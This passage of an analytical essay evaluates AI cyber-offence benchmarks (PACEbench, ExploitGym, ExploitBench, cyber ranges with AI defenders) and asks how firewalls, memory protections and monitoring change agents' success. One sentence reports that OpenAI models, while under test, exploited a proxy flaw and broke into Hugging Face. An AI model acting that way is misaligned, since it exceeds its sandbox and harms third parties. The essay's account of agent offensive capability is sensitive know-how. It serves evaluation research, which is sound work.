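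The choice of flaw probably favoured the filters. The paper's example is SQL injection, which the OWASP rules cover especially thoroughly. A missing permission check like the one in Tutor LMS would have been harder for them to catch. The filters were also the latest stable versions, with no publicly known vulnerabilities, while an owner may be running an old version with years of rule exclusions.

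A test site also has no legitimate visitors, so a builder could set the filter so strictly that the site became unusable without anyone complaining. The paper does not give the strictness level or threshold, or report a check that ordinary requests still worked. These omissions matter particularly for Naxsi, which blocks traffic that differs from what it has learned is normal, because a test site has no normal traffic unless the builder supplies some.

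The models were also not the strongest available, because the researchers mostly chose cheaper versions, arguing that the difference in hacking ability is often marginal. Some OpenAI models occasionally refused to continue when words like "attack" appeared often. The researchers treat DeepSeek-R1's zero result as an outlier, possibly caused by refusals or a slow connection. A determined attacker could choose a different model and allow more than 150 steps.

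Some of the test's weaknesses make the filters look less effective than they might be in practice. A commercial WAF might have had a rule for the exact flaw, and on a deployed site someone might have read the alerts and blocked the agent's IP address.

### The February 2026 repeat

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the PACEbench researchers work, ran the benchmark again with ten newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, give these scores for four of them:

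| Model | Single | Mixed | Chains | Behind a WAF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

The other six models scored 0 behind a WAF. A score of 0.333 means a model solved one of the three tasks, so according to the table, three models got past a filter. But the report's text states that no model succeeded on any of these tasks.

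The table is somewhat more credible than the text. The totals for all three models include the points for the WAF task, so an error in one cell would not explain the conflict. The sentence in the text resembles one in the 2025 paper and could be left over from it. However, it is odd that the table shows MiniMax-M2.1, which scored close to zero on mixed hosts and chains, getting past a filter that stopped Gemini 3 Pro. A fault in the set-up might have let an attempt succeed. Until the laboratory corrects the table or the text, the repeat cannot support a claim that newer models defeat WAFs or that they all fail.

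Comparisons with 2025 are also uncertain, because the laboratory ran the models with a different agent program, CAI. When Liu, Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with both programs, it scored 0.18 lower on single flaws and 0.20 lower on chains with CAI than with their own program, PACEagent. The change of program may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on chains than its predecessor had, and the newer models might have scored higher with PACEagent.

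The repeat covered models available by the end of January 2026, so it did not include GPT-5.3-Codex. No one seems to have published a repeat with that model or its successors, so the best evidence on AI agents and WAFs comes from models at least one generation behind those that nearly solve the bare container targets. A better test would run a current model on the same applications with and without a filter, include flaws other than SQL injection, and confirm that the filter still lets ordinary visitors use the site.

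## Memory protections and the shared host kernel

A request that passes the proxy, the firewall and the login layer reaches the application, which runs on a machine that has its own protections. These would do little against the Tutor LMS flaw, because exploiting a missing permission check causes nothing abnormal in memory for them to detect.

The protections matter for memory-corruption flaws, in which an unexpected input makes a program read or write outside the memory it should be using. Programs written in C and C++ are prone to such flaws. Triggering one often only crashes the program, and an attacker needs many more steps to run code on the machine. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests attacks of this kind and describes the web flaws in CVE-Bench as qualitatively simpler.

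A memory protection leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such protections hinder AI agents by testing them on the same flaws with the protections off and then on. Some protections are part of the program, while others belong to the machine or depend on how the container is started, so a container includes only some of them.

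### Where each protection is set

The kernel gives programs memory and processor time and controls their access to files and devices. Programs request these through system calls. A container image, the package from which a tester starts a container, includes the application and the libraries it needs but no kernel. Every container on a machine makes its system calls to that machine's kernel, which also isolates the containers from one another. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that starts its own kernel.

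| Where it is set | Protection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In the image, at compile time | Stack canary | A secret value in memory that lets the program notice some overwrites and stop |
| In the image, at compile time | Position-independent code | Allows the program's own code to load at a different address each time |
| In the host kernel | Address randomisation (ASLR) | Puts code and data at addresses an attacker cannot predict |
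| In the host kernel | Kernel version | Determines which kernel flaws are present |
| In the host kernel | Access-control modules, such as AppArmor and SELinux | Restrict what a program may do, even if it runs as root |
| At launch | System-call filter | Limits which requests a program can make to the kernel |
| At launch | Capabilities | Divide root's powers, so that a container can have some without the rest |
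| At launch | User namespace | Makes root inside the container an ordinary user outside it |

Some of these protections work only in combination. The main code of a program loads at a random address only if the host has address randomisation turned on and the program was compiled as position-independent code. An access-control module needs both a kernel that supports it and a profile for the container.

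User namespaces can protect the host or help an attacker. Launching a container in its own user namespace protects the host, because an intruder who becomes root in the container has few powers outside it. But a program that can create new user namespaces gains access to parts of the kernel that ordinary users cannot normally reach, and those parts may have flaws. Some administrators therefore use a kernel setting to stop ordinary programs from creating namespaces. ExploitGym counts this restriction as a protection.

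### The same image on two hosts

Suppose two laboratories download the same benchmark image, which contains an old video converter with a memory flaw. In the first laboratory, an engineer turned off address randomisation on the host to track down a bug and never turned it back on, while the second laboratory has it on. An agent may find the converter much easier to attack in the first laboratory, although both would report a score for the same image.

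The launch command can also change a container's protections. Docker, a widely used container tool, applies a system-call filter by default, but a tester can start the same image with an option that removes the filter and grants every Linux capability. This matters most if the agent has to escape the container. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel, which the tester may never have examined.

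Benchmark builders should therefore publish the kernel version, the randomisation setting, any access-control profile and the exact launch command along with the image. ExploitGym publishes much of this information. Its paper states where the researchers turn each protection on or off, and every task comes with a launch script. The paper lists the servers that ran the tests but not their kernel versions.

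Containers in production depend on their hosts in the same way. If the language school's hosting company rebuilds the site's image every week, the site gets new versions of WordPress and its libraries, but the kernel stays the same until someone updates the host. An intruder who exploits a kernel flaw from inside the school's container could reach other customers on the same machine. Some hosting companies avoid this by giving each customer a separate virtual machine.

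Only the compile-time protections would be the same in a test and in production, and only if both use the same build, which they often don't. Wang and colleagues had to recompile most of their ordinary programs because the original copies contained checks that stop a program at its first memory error, which would have ended every attack. Someone deploying the software is more likely to install a package from a Linux distribution, and the large distributions generally turn on canaries and position-independent code.

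### Why a kernel flaw needs a virtual machine

If a tester put a kernel flaw in an ordinary container task, the agent would be attacking the kernel of the tester's own machine. That kernel would also run the grader and any other tasks, so a failed attempt could crash them all and a successful one could give the agent control of them. The host would also need a kernel version with the flaw. Because a machine runs one kernel at a time and ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks use many different builds, no single host could support them all at once.

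Wang and colleagues start a new virtual machine each time the agent connects to a kernel task. The agent controls an unprivileged process in that machine, inside a sandbox that restricts the process's capabilities and namespaces. To succeed, the agent must read a secret from a virtual disk that even root inside a user namespace cannot open, so it has to defeat the kernel's own controls. The researchers can choose the kernel's start-up settings for each task, including KASLR, which randomises the kernel's address.

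A virtual machine of this kind probably has less running on it than a production host. The paper explains that kernel attacks are hard partly because all running processes share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict. An attack that works in a virtual machine with one sandboxed process may therefore be less reliable on a host with fifty busy containers. The paper also notes that a change of version or options can alter a kernel so much that the attacker needs a different strategy, so success on one build is weak evidence about other builds with the same flaw.

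### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym, which its researchers released in May 2026, has 898 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since fixed:

- **Userspace (520 tasks).** These are ordinary programs and libraries, such as the video tool FFmpeg, from 161 projects. Most of the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.
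- **V8 (185 tasks).** V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in Chrome and related browsers.
- **Linux kernel (193 tasks).** These come from a Google programme that rewards working attacks on the kernel and from syzbot, an automated flaw finder.

The agent gets far more help than a one-day test usually provides. It receives the source code, the compiled program, the launch script, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't receive the patch. It must turn the triggering input into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have, and prove this by submitting a secret from the target. An AI judge then reads the record and rejects the attempt if the agent used a flaw other than the one in the task.

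Each type of task has two protections that the researchers can turn on or off separately. For userspace programs, one setting controls stack canaries and the other controls address randomisation together with position-independent code. For the kernel, the protections are KASLR and the restriction on user namespaces. For V8, they are address randomisation and the *heap sandbox*, a compile-time option that confines a memory error to the area that holds a page's JavaScript objects.

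### Results with the protections off

In the main experiment, the protections were off, and each model had one attempt of up to two hours at every task. The model developers had also disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests. The last column below adds attacks that the judge rejected because they used a different flaw.

| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total with any flaw |
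|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Claude Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13%. Some of the tasks may be impossible, because their flaws may not permit code execution. The researchers do not have a working attack for every task, so the highest possible score is unknown. All their runs together, including some with a longer limit, solved 239 tasks.

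In the table, the three strongest models solved V8 and userspace tasks at similar rates, which does not support the paper's description of V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview solved 21% of each, GPT-5.5 solved 14% of userspace tasks and 15% of V8 tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 7% and 8%. The models solved more userspace tasks mainly because there are nearly three times as many of them. The kernel tasks do appear to be harder, since Mythos Preview solved 6% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 11%.

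The looser count in the last column is more relevant to whether an agent could break into a program, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The stricter count is useful for comparing models on the same flaw. By the looser count, GPT-5.5 was nearly level with Mythos Preview. Agents sometimes found a more useful flaw near the assigned one, and in a few cases they gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for another.

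The comparison between the two leading models has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself, and only a Claude model judged them, whereas two judges from different companies assessed most of the others. In a check against human experts, Claude made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an attack that used the wrong flaw. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says that all models had identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper says that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. These weaknesses seem too small to explain the gap between these two models and the rest.

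The time limit mattered only for strong models. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. An attacker who allowed more time would therefore do better with Mythos Preview than the figure of 157 suggests.

### The same tasks with the protections on

Wang and colleagues then switched on the standard protections and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Each denominator below is therefore the number of tasks that model originally solved, not the number in the full benchmark.

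| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 (6%) |
| The other four models combined | 0 of 30 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 38 |

The paper reports that agents still succeeded on 37 userspace tasks, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks. These figures are summed over the models, so a task solved by two models counts twice, and the number of different tasks solved may be lower.

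This design is much more informative than the PACEbench test of web application firewalls, which did not run the same applications without a firewall. Here the flaw, program and model are the same in both runs, and the agent has already exploited the flaw with the protections off. A failure with them on is therefore more likely to be due to the protections.

In one example, GPT-5.4 exploited a flaw in V8. The input it was given crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still developed that input into a working attack on the normal version. When the researchers restored the protections, it could no longer run code.

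The drop still probably overstates the effect of the protections. The researchers selected tasks that a model had solved in a single attempt, and agents' results vary between attempts. If a model solves each task in a group half the time, it will fail about half of its earlier successes on a second attempt, even if the target has not changed. A second run with the protections still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance, but the paper does not report one. The 45 tasks that Mythos Preview solved, 5% of the full benchmark, may also slightly underestimate what it would have solved if every task had been run with the protections on, because it might have solved a few that it had failed the first time.

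The researchers can switch the protections separately but report only their combined effect, so the results also don't show which protection was responsible. This is a particular problem for the kernel tasks. Restricting user namespaces can make the faulty code unreachable, in which case the task is impossible and failing it isn't evidence about the agent's skill. KASLR leaves the flaw reachable but makes the attack more difficult. Both kinds of failure are good for the system's owner, but only failures caused by KASLR are likely to become less common as models improve.

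The protections affected some models much more than others, which may be the most useful finding for the realism gap. They eliminated every success of the four weakest models, 94% of GPT-5.4's, 82% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's. Evaluators therefore can't lower scores from unprotected containers by a standard percentage to account for memory protections. Even within this study, a reduction based on GPT-5.4's results would have been far too large for Mythos Preview.

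### What the protected tasks leave out

The protected tasks are still bare targets in most other respects. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw or work out how to reach it. This may help less than it seems, because Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the weaker models in their results, to write triggering inputs for some of the userspace flaws. However, they kept only the inputs that worked, and the paper does not give the failure rate.

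The V8 tasks run the engine without the rest of the browser. In Chrome, V8 runs in a sandboxed process with limited access to the computer, so an attacker who controls V8 may control only one browser tab and need another flaw to get further. The victim must also open the attacker's page, whereas the agent in the test sends its code straight to the engine.

Flaws from OSS-Fuzz are often in libraries, and the test feeds input to the library through a chosen entry point. An application that uses the library might reject that input before passing it on, or might never call the faulty function. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts with the ability to run a process on the machine. An outside attacker would first have to gain that access, perhaps by breaking into a website that runs there.

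During the test, the agent can also reset the target to a clean state and try again, so an attack that works once in twenty attempts can still earn full credit. On a deployed server, the nineteen failed attempts might crash the service and alert its owner. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, which is why buyers of such attacks value reliability.

Other features of the test understate the agents' ability. The agents had one attempt per task and no specialised tools for analysing flaws, and the judge rejected attacks that used a flaw other than the one being tested. An attacker could also run several models to solve more tasks. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks.

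### Later scores

Newer models do much better on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version with fewer safeguards) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (version with fewer safeguards) | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that a specialised version of GPT-5.6 outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol.

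The test conditions have changed since May. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks. This version keeps the agent offline throughout, whereas the original let agents install software packages through a proxy. OpenAI's models were taking the benchmark in July when they exploited a flaw in such a proxy and then broke into the company Hugging Face, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). OpenAI also set no time limit for its own two models, though it says this had little effect because they work quickly.

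These changes prevent an exact comparison with Mythos Preview's 17%, but they are unlikely to account for most of the increase. Astra solved about 368 tasks (42.4%), while all the May runs solved 239 between them. At least some of the tasks that looked impossible in May were solvable but too hard for the models of the time.

Neither OpenAI document states whether the protections were on. They were probably off, as in the original main experiment. If so, the new scores don't measure performance against protected targets. No one seems to have published a repeat of the paired test with a model newer than GPT-5.5.

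ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 flaws, provides some indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes its targets as default release builds with the heap sandbox, address randomisation and stack canaries enabled. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41, a far higher share than the 17 of 185 V8 tasks it is known to have solved in ExploitGym with protections on. However, the agent has advantages in ExploitBench, which supplies the patch for each flaw and gave Mythos Preview several attempts. Success rates can therefore differ widely between benchmarks even when much the same protections are enabled in the same program.

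Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, counting the best of five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI thinks memorised material may have inflated this result. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published one that it had memorised. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, after the model's training data ended, and Astra scored 39.0% on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed longer attempts.

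The 39.0% is the better indication of how Astra would do against a protected V8 engine with a flaw it had not seen before. The protections that stopped most attacks in May seem to be a smaller obstacle to the newest model, but how much they still hinder it is unknown without an unprotected run on the same 20 flaws. OpenAI has also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, which comes closer to the conditions an attacker would face.

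## Logging, detection and response

A filter or a memory protection acts on an attack as it arrives. Monitoring usually records the attacker's action without blocking it, which gives an active defender (a person or automated system that watches for attacks and acts to stop them) a chance to prevent the next one. The defender can do little about an attack that finishes in one request, but much more about one that needs hundreds of steps.

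### From an action to a response

If an agent tries several hundred passwords on the language school's administrator login at two in the morning, four things have to happen before anyone stops it.

| Step | At the language school | Common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Event recorded | The web server writes each failed login to a log | Nobody turned on logging, or the machine keeps its logs for only a day |
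| Alert raised | A rule notices the run of failures and sends an email | No rule covers this kind of event, or the owner relaxed the rule after false alarms |
| Alert read | The administrator opens the email and recognises an attack | Everyone is asleep, or the email is one of hundreds |
| Access cut | The administrator blocks the sender and resets the password | The block comes too late, is on the wrong machine or leaves another way in |

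Some organisations fail at the first step, logging, without knowing it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that some intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for long periods on devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack the usual logging. Other organisations fail at the third step, response, because nobody reads the alerts from their log-only firewall.

Software can also read the logs and block attacks itself. That removes the delay of waiting for a person, but false alarms give owners a reason to loosen the blocking rules, as with a firewall.

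When the target is a bare container, the testers keep a full record of what the agent did, but they read it only after the test. They also restart the service if it crashes, so the agent loses only time and tokens when an attempt fails.

### A simple model of survival

Let *d* be the probability that one action by the attacker triggers a response that ends the attack. If every action carries the same independent risk, an attack of *n* actions survives with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. With *d* = 0.5% and *n* = 225, this is about 0.32. In the container *d* is zero, so the probability is 1.

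Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured *d* for AI agents on deployed systems. *d* would be 0.5%, for example, if the defender's systems recorded half of all actions, a tenth of the recorded actions raised an alert, someone read a fifth of the alerts, and half of the alerts read led to a block in time. Because *d* is the product of these four fractions, it is zero if any of them is zero.

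The result is very sensitive to both inputs:

| Risk per action | 2 actions | 225 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.01 | Under 0.001 |

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the chance of detecting one attempt doesn't depend on earlier attempts. If the school doesn't log failed logins, the three-hundredth guess is no more likely to be noticed than the first. If it does, an alert rule may not trigger for the first twenty failures and then trigger almost certainly. An administrator who has just read one alert will also look more closely at the next.

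Organisations also differ from one another, so using an average *d* makes detection look more protective than it is. Suppose that half of all organisations never respond, while the other half have a 1% chance of stopping the attack at each action. The attack then survives everywhere in the first half and about 10% of the time in the second, or 55% of the time overall. Applying the average *d* of 0.5% to every organisation would put survival at only 32%.

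The model also counts actions without including time, although a response that takes an hour to arrive cannot stop an attack that takes forty minutes. And "action" is an imprecise unit, since one command might read a local file and the next might start a scanner that contacts a thousand machines.

Finally, *n* can vary for the same attack. An agent that took 225 steps in a container faced no penalty for mistakes, and it might take fewer steps if told that mistakes would have consequences.

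### What the ranges include

Cyber ranges are more realistic than single containers in several ways, but mostly not in monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares openly downloadable models with closed ones, partly on a range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI cautions that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties, so an agent could presumably set off an alarm at every step and still get full marks.

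AISI's caveat compares the range with "well-defended environments". It is a good reason to doubt that a model that completes the range could attack a bank as successfully, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could succeed against a company where nobody watches the logs.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, did put some defences into their ranges. The network part of their benchmark has eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 113 play no part in the intended attack. An agent has up to 500 steps and two hours, and earns credit for each machine on which it leaves a marker file. The paper mentions three kinds of defence, but the account of what ran, and where, is thin:

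- **Anti-virus software.** Some ranges had it. When it deleted a file that an agent had planted, agents could produce a changed version and quickly regain access.
- **Endpoint detection.** Such a program watches what runs on a machine and can stop it. The paper lists this among the conditions that ranges should include. The closest thing it describes in a particular range is a monitoring program in range 6, which isolates suspicious files and blocks malicious activity.
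- **A monitoring operator.** In "selected ranges", another AI agent played a defender who reacted to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The paper does not name these ranges or give separate results for them.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rate, 31.7% over three attempts. The other five models averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. These figures pool all eight ranges, and the researchers did not run any range with its defences switched off. They chart each range separately, but the ranges also differ in applications and layout, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the defences.

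It is unclear which ranges had defences. The paper's list of techniques marks ranges 2, 5, 6 and 8 as requiring the agent to get past defences, but its main case study of a "defended" range covers range 1.

The benchmark's most useful evidence on detection is a remark that agents repeatedly set off honeypots, decoy services that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, and left warnings in the logs. On a monitored network, those events are the most likely to bring a response. They don't affect the score, and agents were told to "iterate aggressively" and use as much of their 500-step budget as possible. The behaviour may therefore show only that the agents followed their instructions. Liu, Dai and colleagues treat stealth as something agents still find hard, but the benchmark can't establish that because agents were neither asked to be stealthy nor scored on it.

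### Twenty attacks against AI defenders

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, has run the most direct experiments on active defence. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and gave it five personas, each imitating a known hacking group, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each persona attacked each of two ranges twice, once against Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender and once against alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics built, for a total of 20 runs.

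The enterprise range has about 20 machines and models a technology company's network, with preset passwords on several devices and on the monitoring software. The military range has about 15 machines, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency, and its firewalls and isolated network segments restrict movement much more. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, which gave it time to *harden* the network by changing passwords and adding firewall rules. The attacker then had about five and a half hours.

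Each cell below shows the number of machines the attacker fully controlled, then the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first detection.

| Persona | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6; 30 min | 12; 8 min | 0; 90 min | 0; no time given |
| APT29 | 3; 2 h 1 min | 6; 35 min | 0; 35 min | 0; 16 min |
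| APT41 | 4; 21 min | 11; never | 0; 23 min | 0; never |
| APT44 | 2; 49 min | 10; 2 h | 0; 10 min | 2; no time given |
| Lazarus | 8; never | 10; never | 0; 14 min | 0; no time given |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as defended or drawn. The difference is real but slightly less clear than they present it. They define a compromise as control of the whole Windows domain or of at least three machines, but they count one enterprise run as a compromise even though the APT44 persona took only two machines, both firewalls. The persona also took two machines in a military run, which they count as a defence because the defender's session had already ended.

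Detection time predicted the outcome poorly, as the paper notes. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in the run where the attacker went on to take all 12 machines. In one military run, the defender never noticed the attacker, who still made no progress. (The paper's text counts three undetected attacks, but its table lists four.) Several defenders noticed an attack but failed to respond effectively, and some locked themselves out of their own systems while trying to secure them.

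The researchers also credit the segmentation of the military network and the replacement of preset passwords before the attack began. Both explanations are plausible, but the ranges differ in many ways, so comparing two of them can't show that segmentation was decisive. The password changes were also hardening and would have helped even if nobody had been monitoring the network.

Monitoring software also helped the attackers. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's management tool, which still had its default password, and used it to control other machines. A bare container has no such tool, so in this respect it makes the attacker's job harder.

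### The same ranges without a defender

The 20 runs had no undefended control. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the company, includes one for the same two ranges, also with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker.

| Range | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
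| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None, several sessions | About 48 h in total | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The paper reports that the Opus defender cut the number of enterprise machines lost by 45%, from 11 to 6. The 11 comes from whichever of two undefended sessions saw the attacker take more machines. The other undefended session also ended at 6, although crashes on some workstations had limited the attacker. The attacker's slower progress against the defender, at 12 hours instead of 4, is better evidence of an effect, but it comes from a single run.

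The drop from 16 machines to none on the military range is partly due to a difference in running time. The attacker on the undefended range needed about 48 hours to reach 16, and its first session, of just over four hours, yielded only 3. Three against zero is the fairer comparison for runs of about that length. The ten military runs in the later paper were also much shorter than 48 hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the result because the attackers had run out of ideas, but the attacker on the undefended range also had long sessions with little progress before it broke through.

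These runs include one good example of logging, detection and response working together. On the military range, the attacker's scans produced 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The Opus defender read them and had blocked the attacker at the firewalls and mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed.

On the enterprise range, the same model detected 6,192 password guesses, blocked their source and changed every domain password. But it did not change the preset password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker read the new passwords in those records and took control of the domain.

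The attacker also got nothing when alias2-mini defended the military range, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that the range already had. The defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network.

They report complete prevention, again through hardening, on two further networks of 6 and 30 machines, where attackers facing no defenders had captured 6 of 6 and 20 of 30 targets in an hour. On the larger network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable, and the paper reports no check that legitimate users could still get in. A single defender on one of the 30 machines barely helped, and the attacker still captured 18 to 21 targets. This result and alias2-mini's enterprise defeat don't fit the paper's headline claim that defenders cut attackers' success to between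 0 and 55%. The later paper misquotes that range as a reduction *by* 0 to 55%.

Alias Robotics sells this kind of defence. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the results to promote alias2-mini to governments and claims that "to counter an AI, you need an AI". Balassone and colleagues nevertheless declare no competing interests. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the tables more than the summaries, but I don't think it justifies dismissing the experiments. The detailed results are often unflattering to the company's own model, which lost an average of 9.8 enterprise machines per run, against 4.6 for Opus.

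The set-up is unusual in both its defender and its attackers. Few organisations have a defender that reads alerts continuously, holds every administrator password and gets half an hour's notice. The attackers were conspicuous, making over 80,000 password guesses in one run, and Claude Opus 4.6 is a much weaker attacker than the leading models on ExploitGym.

### How quickly organisations notice intruders

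One view is that container scores are much too high because detection is the most important thing containers leave out. The opposing view is that many organisations don't notice intruders for days or weeks, so a container without detection is fairly realistic for them.

Official statistics on time to detection seem to be lacking. The best-known figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations during 2025. The median *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to Fixed Intel's summary of the report, the median was 146 days in 2015, and 34% of victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion from someone outside their organisation.

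The Lazarus persona took over the enterprise range's domain in 84 minutes, about 1/240 of the fourteen days that the median victim in Mandiant's sample took to notice an intrusion. If an agent could work at anything like this speed on a deployed network, it would finish long before such a victim noticed.

That inference needs care because the sample includes only intrusions serious enough for someone to call in an outside investigator. Omitting attacks that the victim's staff stopped within minutes makes the median too long as an estimate for all attacks, while omitting intrusions that nobody ever found makes it too short. The intruders were also mostly people, some of whom took great care to stay hidden. An agent that scans everything and guesses thousands of passwords might be noticed much sooner, at least where a detection rule covers that behavior.

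I think the second view is right about a large share of organisations, but the first is right about those whose compromise would matter most, because they are more likely to pay people to watch their networks. The length of the attack also matters. Exploiting a flaw like the one in Tutor LMS may take only a few requests once the agent knows what to send, and the survival formula then gives a chance of survival close to 1 at any plausible level of risk. Monitoring should therefore only slightly lower the estimate of instance success for simple web flaws. It could greatly lower the chance of compromising a whole organisation, because the agent has to search for passwords, move between machines and stay connected for hours.

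Late detection can still limit the damage. An administrator who finds the intruder on the fourteenth day can end its access and prevent further theft, but can't recover the student records it copied on the first day.

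## Other machines, accounts and users around the service

The network around a service adds steps that make an attack harder, but also routes that make it easier. An attacker who breaks into the language school's website does not yet have its payroll records or staff email, which are on other machines. The website may run at a hosting company with no connection to the school's office. But the attacker could also get to the payroll records without the website, by trying a teacher's reused password, an old file server in the office, or an email that sends the accountant to a fake login page.

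### Steps and routes

If an attack needs *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that solves nine container tasks in ten could therefore fail about four times in ten at an attack made up of five such tasks, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59.

An attacker needs only one route to work. With *k* independent routes that each work with probability *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If the school has ten employees, and each has a 0.1 chance of giving a password to a convincing impostor, the attacker gets at least one password with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

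| Number of steps or routes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works, at 0.9 each | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| At least one route works, at 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

A real network adds more steps to an attack and more routes to try. If an agent completes each step 60% of the time, a five-step route works 8% of the time, but with ten such routes the agent gets in 55% of the time.

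Many machines on a network are not on any route to the attacker's target, but examining them still takes time. If one machine in twenty is useful and the agent uses ten actions on each, it will need about 105 actions on average to find and examine the right one. On a network with an active defender, each action also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Scores in PACEbench fell when agents faced several services at once, though the design did not isolate the effect of the harmless services.

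### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume that the outcome of one step or route does not affect the others, which is rarely true of a real network.

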